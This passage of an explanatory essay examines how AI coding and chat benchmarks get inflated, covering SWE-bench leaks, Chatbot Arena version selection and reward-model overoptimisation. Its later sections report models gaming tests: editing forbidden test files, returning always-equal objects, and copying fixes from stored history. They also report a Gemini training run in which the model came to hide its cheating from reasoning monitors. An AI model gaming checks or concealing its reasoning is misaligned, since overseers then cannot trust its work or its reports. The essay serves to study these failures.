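*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model could have seen the fix. It starts with pieces of code that recur within a project but are rare elsewhere. If a model can complete many of these from their opening words, it has probably trained on the project. *BenchChecker* then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended, and if so, counts the task as leaked.

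Every closed model that Wu and colleagues analysed had trained on the benchmark's projects. For most of the ten best submissions as of October 2025, only 174 of the 500 problems counted as clean. Yet the ten submissions' success rates were only 5% to 12% lower on those problems than on the full set. The best submission solved 78.8% of the full set and 74.7% of the clean problems.

The clean problems are also harder, which accounts for part of even that drop. Problems that take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set and 8% of the full set. If the best submission had kept its usual success rate at each level of difficulty, it would still have dropped to 76.3% on the clean set. That leaves 1.6 points of its 4.1-point drop that could be due to leaks. For the submission with the largest drop, the same calculation leaves 5.3 of 8.3 points.

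The order of the ten submissions hardly changes on the clean problems. The best submissions built on models from ByteDance, Anthropic and OpenAI score 78.8%, 76.8% and 71.8% on the full set, and 74.7%, 70.1% and 64.4% on the clean problems. So the leak seems mostly to have raised scores without changing the ranking, as in the inflated exam. But three developers are a small sample, and seven of the ten submissions use Claude models, which would have been trained on much the same code.

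As with school arithmetic, the effect was smaller for better models. Success rates were 42.5% lower on clean problems in 2023, but only 5.2% lower by 2025.

Other evidence suggests that memory still matters for some tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models correctly named the paths of files in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside it. Many of the correct answers were evidently guesses, since file names are often predictable, but the difference is large. In June 2026, the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38, nearly all of it by recalling public fixes from training. Security fixes may be an extreme case, and the 200 tasks came from a different benchmark.

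### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A solution can pass every test and still be one that no project would want. To check this, the research organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. The solutions came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

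The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, and the models' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the reported fault.

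METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. The gap would exist even if no developer had trained for the benchmark, because tests cover only part of what maintainers want.

A growing gap between test scores and maintainer approval would be better evidence of Goodhart's law. METR found that test scores rose about 10 points a year faster, but this result is shaky because the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

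METR's results are also in some tension with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. With so few problems, the true share of such problems could be as high as 19%. OpenAI also picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests should be most common, while METR's sample included solutions from weaker models, which often fail fair tests. Maintainers may also reject a working solution because of its style.

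Models can also rank differently by code quality than by passing tests. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark, has a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" rate that also counts design quality (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*).

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
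| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first to last. METR's maintainers had likewise found the code quality of the earlier GPT-5 substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A team that must maintain the code for years would choose badly if it relied on the basic rate. OpenAI may have trained its models harder to pass tests, or Anthropic may have put more work into style, but we can't tell which from the scores.

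### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to fix Verified's weaknesses. Its 1,865 problems are longer than Verified's and come from 41 projects. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* says that 18 of these projects are private code acquired from startups. The 731 public problems come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The paper describes these licences as a legal deterrent to training on the code.

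OpenAI had already run its leak test on Pro when it recommended the benchmark in February. It found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to Pro because models were approaching the ceiling of older benchmarks (CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

SWE-bench Pro spread the models' scores out again. This table combines developers' own figures from Anthropic's system card and a June compilation by R&D World (2026).

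| Model | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |

The models' scores span 15 points on Verified and 27 on Pro, and the order is the same except for the last two models, which are less than a point apart on both. Verified could apparently still rank models this far apart. But five of the six models come from one developer, so the table provides little evidence about comparisons between developers.

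#### The audits of Pro

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an outside programmer who had used Claude to audit 100 random Pro problems warned that Pro was much worse than Verified. Many Pro tests barely checked the requested feature. One required a filter called "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail.

OpenAI came to a similar view in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then examined those, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the whole set). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged problem, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one problem whose instructions specify one space while the hidden test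 requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and this time it didn't name a replacement.

The ceiling calculation here should exclude broken problems whose tests check too little, since these let incomplete solutions pass rather than fail good ones. This was the main fault in about 30 of the 200 problems that the agents' review counted as broken, and in about 69 of the engineers' 249. That leaves about 170 problems by the agents' count, or 180 by the engineers', that might wrongly fail a good solution, and a ceiling of 77% or 75%. The best score at the time was 80.3%, so here too the leading model must have passed at least a few dozen problems that OpenAI considered unfair.

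In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history, The Decoder reports. To prevent such copying, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a test called DeepSWE, and the change put OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had scored only 31 on Pro. The switch to DeepSWE raised its overall score from 65 to 76, compared with 73 for Claude Opus 4.8. Pro may have underrated GPT-5.5 because other models copied more, or because strict tests happened to reject its way of writing code. DeepSWE may also just suit GPT-5.5 better.

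### Which causes involve other developers?

SWE-bench Verified would have had both problems even if only one developer had ever used it, so neither is a form of crowding. The bad tests would have been just as bad, since programmers wrote them to check one particular change. The developer's models would also have eventually reached the top of the scale, though perhaps later without rivals to push them.

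The number of developers didn't cause the answers to leak, though the leak looks more like crowding because it affected every major developer at once. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, and a lone developer would have trained on Django's code anyway, because a coding model needs to know Django. One developer's training on that code also doesn't put the answers into another's model.

The benchmark's popularity could still have made the leak worse. People discuss a popular benchmark's problems online, copy its files and publish their models' solutions, all of which can end up in the next model's training data. The SWE-bench leaderboard itself has public records of submissions. Nobody has measured how much of the memorisation came from such material and how much from the projects' own code. Separating the two would require comparing the benchmark's fixes with other fixes of the same age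 and difficulty from the same projects. Heiner says Surge made roughly this comparison, but he gives no figures.

Of the possible causes, deliberate targeting most resembles crowding, because developers have more reason to chase a score when customers use it to compare them with rivals. It also has the least direct evidence. Heiner points out that answers can leak without anyone deciding to train on them, because keeping them out of the training data takes effort. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Developers may have trained heavily on similar problems, but their models were also getting much better at programming in general.

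The timing doesn't favour crowding as the main explanation either. Verified didn't exist in 2023, and by 2025 it was the industry's standard coding test. If any damage from leaks depended mainly on how many developers were competing, it should have grown over that period. But in the figures from Wu and colleagues, it shrank to about an eighth of its earlier size.

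## Chatbot Arena and the choice of which model to show

Chatbot Arena has no answer key for a model to memorise, unlike SWE-bench. It is a website where anyone can type a question and get answers from two AI models whose names are hidden. The user picks the better answer, calls a tie or says both are bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which sells detailed evaluations to AI developers whose models it also ranks. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

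### From votes to ratings

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single number R. Ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the votes between them, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%. The site can compare two models that were never matched against each other by using their results against shared opponents to estimate how often one would beat the other.

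*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between closely related models are more lopsided than a single rating per model implies. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard.

The questions aren't all new either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, reports that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 recurred word for word in January 2025. Leaked answers can't explain a high rating, because a developer who knew a question in advance would still need an answer that strangers prefer. But a developer can still test many versions and release the one that rates best, or learn what voters like.

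### Twenty-seven versions

Singh and colleagues drew on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the team work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. To find unreleased models, they collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. A developer could see how each version scored, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

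Singh and colleagues describe this as an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine. Even so, a policy open to every developer is most useful to those that know about it and have many versions to test.

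The operators also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. This doesn't prevent selection, since the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

### How much of the best score is luck?

If a developer tests several equally good versions of a model, the one with the highest rating probably got lucky. With 27 versions and a standard error of 10 points on each rating, the highest rating is expected to be 20 points, or 2.0 standard errors, above the true value.

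| Versions tested | Expected overrating of the best one | Chance that it outranks an equally good rival tested once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 67% |
| 5 | 12 points | 83% |
| 10 | 15 points | 91% |
| 27 | 20 points | 96% |
| 50 | 22 points | 98% |

The last column is N / (N + 1), because each of the N + 1 ratings is equally likely to be the highest.

If every developer tests 27 versions, all the published ratings go up by about 20 points, as in the inflated exam. The ranking becomes a little more accurate, because the best of 27 ratings varies by only about 5 points from one attempt to the next, compared with 10 for a single rating. The ranking becomes misleading when only some developers can test many versions. A rival that is truly 20 points better but tests only once then finishes ahead of a developer that tests 27 versions only about half the time. Each additional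 test adds less to the expected best rating, so a developer with ten versions is at a disadvantage of less than 5 points against one with 27.

As in trading, newcomers reduce the advantage of early entrants. But here the signal gets better for buyers as more developers join, so crowding doesn't seem to be ruining it.

#### The dispute over the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

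A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. If opponents are about equally strong and 35% of votes are ties, as Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated models, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about

280 / √n

points. With 3,000 votes for each version, that is 5.1 points, and the best of 50 would look 11 or 12 points too good. With 1,000 votes, the least that Arena normally requires, the best of 27 would look 18 points too good. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require the scores to vary with a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than luck could produce.

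The bonus also shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena pools them with the old ones, an 18-point bonus based on 1,000 votes falls to 6 points after 2,000 more votes. By then, the developer has already quoted the higher score in its launch announcement.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted the same image-reading model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and the gap is indeed unremarkable, since two identical models with margins of about 21 points on each score would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and that gap is probably not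 all luck.

If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring of 27 versions should appear 28 points above average, and half of that lead is real and will last. LMArena sees this kind of selection as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. Whether users benefit depends on what the voters reward.

### Training on Arena's data

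A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every question users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena disputed their figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

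To test how much such data help, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, with a different share of Arena conversations in each copy's training data. A GPT-4o model then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. They also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to check general knowledge.

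| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. If the gain carried over fully to human votes, it would add about 200 rating points.

LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings reportedly have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) later found weaker agreement when AI judges ranked models by comparing each with a fixed opponent, as ArenaHard does. For a dozen different opponents, the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking (Kendall's tau) was between 0.43 and 0.54, so the two rankings agreed on only 71%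 to 77% of pairs of models.

The experiment probably shows a real effect, but its size is uncertain. The gain may still be useful, since practice on real users' questions could teach a model to answer them better, and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't measure that improvement.

### Llama 4 and the taste of voters

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it in second place. The model that people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, The Decoder reported. It was still a respectable model, ranking 15th of 101 on Epoch's capabilities index at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

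LMArena said in a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised "to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of its battles and tightened its rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in The Decoder). Luck among 27 versions is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places, and tuning for voters' taste explains it more easily.

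The published battles gave some idea of that taste. One reader quoted on the blog thezvi found the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and joked that the way to win is to start by praising the user. Voters also tend to favour long answers with many headings, bold text and lists.

In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had introduced "style control" to separate such effects from substance. It adds the differences in style to the rating model:

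log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + k × d

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is the difference in some feature of their answers, such as length, and k is the effect of that feature on votes across the site. Suppose answers twice as long win 60% of the time when everything else is equal. A model that always writes twice as much as an equally good rival would normally rate 70 points higher. With style control, the calculation attributes those 70 points to length and gives both models the same rating.

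LMSYS controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists, but not for flattery, so a model keeps any votes it wins by complimenting the user. The method also doesn't separate long answers that won because they looked thorough from those that won because they contained more useful information, so it may take away credit that a model deserves.

### How the leaderboard runs in 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

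| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Developers may still test in private and withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only the system's capacity |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
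| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

So developers can still pick the best of many, but Arena now limits what they gain by it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena also filters out excess copies of very common questions, about 10% of all votes, and questions that try to make a model reveal its name.

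In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, a reward model trained on past votes that can rate a new model in under an hour. Its rankings correlated above 0.98 with those from live votes. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the best of a large pool of models before a full test, which would make selection faster for developers with many versions.

### Does the ranking predict what users want?

The votes are better than random. In a check for *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that can search the web, three experts judged 100 pairs of answers. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

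Voters also seem to have stayed consistent about which of two answers they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%, so people became harder to please. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Because the models were frozen, the study can't show whether newer models rose in the rankings by exploiting voters' taste.

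In July 2026, Arena had AI agents check more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal". Most of the top models lose points when accuracy counts for more. Some of this mismatch is expected, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but wins few votes. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a 25% weight.

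The trend over time is more worrying for anyone who uses the ranking to judge accuracy. Nearly every developer's models have become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's have also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models has stayed about the same over the past year. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern if developers were tuning for votes, but it would also appear if their models had improved in other ways that voters value, such as writing better code or following instructions more closely.

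## Reward models under optimisation by one developer and by many

Human votes, the target on Chatbot Arena, come in too slowly to guide the thousands of small adjustments in a training run, so developers use a reward model's predictions instead. A developer can use a reward model that nobody else has. If its scores then stop tracking what people want, crowding can't be the cause.

### One developer and one reward model

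Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the reward model becomes unreliable. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they instead used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

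They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that it becomes more likely to write answers the proxy scores highly. Both methods shift the answers away from those the starting model would have given. KL divergence measures the size of the shift, and it is zero if every answer is as likely as before. For best-of-n sampling it equals

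ln n − (n − 1) / n

Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, as their measure of distance. Picking the best of 10 answers gives a d of 1.2, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4 and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. If the starting model's gold score is zero, the gold score after optimisation is close to

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a describes the gain from optimisation, and b describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. The constants depend on the method, and the table uses a = 1 for both methods, with b = 0.1 for best-of-n sampling and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

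| Distance d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 15 | −7.5 | −1.2 |

With these numbers, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

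The best-of-n column is an illustration, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted their results for up to 60,000 well. With a worse proxy, where b is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and is half as high.

Larger proxies, up to 3 billion parameters, had a smaller b. More data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than guessing. The size of the language model made little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues warn that models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy might not follow these formulas.

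The shape of the curve also suggests why the gold score falls. If the proxy's only flaw were random, normally distributed noise (the regressional variant of Goodhart's law), the gold score would rise less than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. In this variant, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, for example, and keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

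#### More data and fresh reward models

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on pairs of answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, picking the best of those 2M can't be expected to gain more than about σ√(2 ln 2M). The KL divergence, K, sets a limit of its own, σ√(2K). The gain can't exceed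 the smaller of

σ√(2K) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. Letting K grow much beyond ln(pM) therefore adds risk without adding to the possible gain.

If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the sensible K but raises the limit on the gain only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, because logarithms grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

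A developer can also stop from time to time, collect judgements of the language model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by

b d ln k

In the reinforcement-learning example, three rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.8 if each new reward model were as good in its range as the first. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining reduced overoptimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

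### Passing tests by cheating

Developers also reward coding models for passing tests, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model but far from perfect. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit such tests. It takes problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming puzzles, and alters the tests to contradict the problem descriptions. A test that expected f(2) to be 4 might now expect 5. The model is told to follow the description rather than the tests and to stop if the two disagree, so it can pass only by cheating.

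When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems but only 2.9% of the puzzles. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or counting how often a test called a function and changing the answer accordingly.

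Small changes to the set-up had large effects on cheating. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flaw. On the SWE-bench version of the contradictory tests, letting it flag a problem for a human cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. SWE-bench itself hides its tests, so these results don't mean its published scores are inflated. The results are more worrying for training in which a model can see the tests that determine its reward.

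*ImpossibleBench* tests finished models, so it can't show where they learned to cheat. Two other studies suggest that models learn to cheat during training. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could see their own running score. The agents came to pursue the displayed score at the expense of the real task, even in areas outside their training. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which researchers deliberately put loopholes into four training exercises, and more capable models exploited them more often.

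By late 2026 cheating was still common, but its frequency varied widely between models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 settings (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). If cheating came mainly from something all developers shared, these rates would probably be closer together.

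#### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can search it for signs of cheating. Google damaged this signal on its own, in one training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

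Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If cheating itself rose by that much, every 100 cheats at the start would have grown to 126. Unmentioned cheats would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

The run was small and didn't produce a released model. But in a comparable Google run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

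### What developers share

If a second developer downloaded the proxy from Gao and colleagues' experiment and optimised the same language model against it, they would get the same curve, with the same a and b. So would a hundredth developer, because a reward model is a file and using one copy doesn't alter the others. Sharing a reward model can spread a flaw to many AI models, but it would make the flaw worse only if one developer's use changed another's results.

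Shared models and data are easy to find in published research. Aouad and colleagues use a public reward model that Nvidia built on Meta's Llama as their gold model, build their proxies on Alibaba's Qwen3, and take their questions from Arena. Researchers also often use the same few commercial models as judges. The leading developers keep their reward models and most of their preference data private, so outsiders can't tell how much those overlap.

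Even separately trained reward models can have the same flaws. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues trained several reward models on the same human comparisons. Raising the score from one often failed to raise the score from another, so some errors were specific to each model. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduced cheating, and it helped more if the models had also been pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on general text). But some forms of cheating still worked after averaging because every reward model had the same flaw.

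A formula shows why averaging has a limit. If each of k reward models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models removes 40% of the error variance, and averaging more can never remove more than half. Gao and colleagues give this kind of correlation as a reason their results might not apply in real use. Their gold and proxy models were both versions of GPT-3, and an answer that exploited a weakness they shared would have counted as a real improvement.

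Language models also make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Shared training data could explain this. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same error.

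Correlated errors make one model less useful for checking another. If two models are each wrong on 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1%, so the second model can catch nine tenths of the first one's mistakes. If a shared flaw gives their mistakes a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of cases, and the second can catch fewer than half of the first one's mistakes, even though each model is as accurate as before.

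#### When everyone uses the same good tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared tool can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. They model firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. In a simplified version, two firms choose one after the other, in random order, and only one candidate is good. Each firm's own staff identify that candidate half the time, independently of the other firm. A commercial algorithm identifies the good candidate 70% of the time, but when it fails, it ranks that candidate far down the list for every firm that uses it. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

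| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, compared with 37.5% if both had relied on their staff. The algorithm is just as accurate when both use it, but the second firm no longer independently assesses the people the first one missed.

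This resembles crowding in that one firm's use of the tool makes it less valuable to the other, but only because both firms want the same person and only one can hire them. Two developers that train against the same reward model don't compete for its high-scoring answers, because both of their models can give the same good answer. The loss of a second look does carry over to customers, since asking several models doesn't help if they all reject the same sound argument.

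#### Ways for flaws to pass between developers

Developers who buy the same training exercises from specialist companies could end up with the same flaw in their models. If an exercise has a loophole like those in the IBM experiments, every customer's model may learn the same shortcut. Selling the exercise to a second customer doesn't change what the first customer's model learns, though. The contracts are mostly private, so it is hard to say how often models share a flaw for this reason.

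In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Early in 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. If so, DeepSeek's model may have learned to give answers that Claude wrongly rates highly. A model can copy another's visible mistakes whatever base model it started from. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found that some traits can also pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. In one case, a model that "liked" owls passed on the preference through lists of numbers. This worked only when both models started from the same base model, which is rarely the case for two leading developers.

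Distillation would make a flaw worse only if the copies entered the data used to train reward models. For example, one developer's model might generate thousands of published answers that exploit a judge's bias towards confident prose, and another developer might then collect them as examples of good writing and train its next reward model on them. This is possible, but none of the studies described here tested whether a reward model got worse at predicting human judgement because other developers' outputs had entered its data.

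Wider use could also improve a reward model. Retraining works because it corrects the proxy on the kinds of answers that optimisation produces, and a hundred developers will produce more of those than one. If the owner of a public reward model collects these answers and retrains the model on them, all its users benefit. Pooling the original comparisons helps less. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, if ten developers each put 100,000 comparisons into a common pool, the limit on their gain rises by only about 9%, and all ten take on any errors in it.

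### Cheating that spreads among agents

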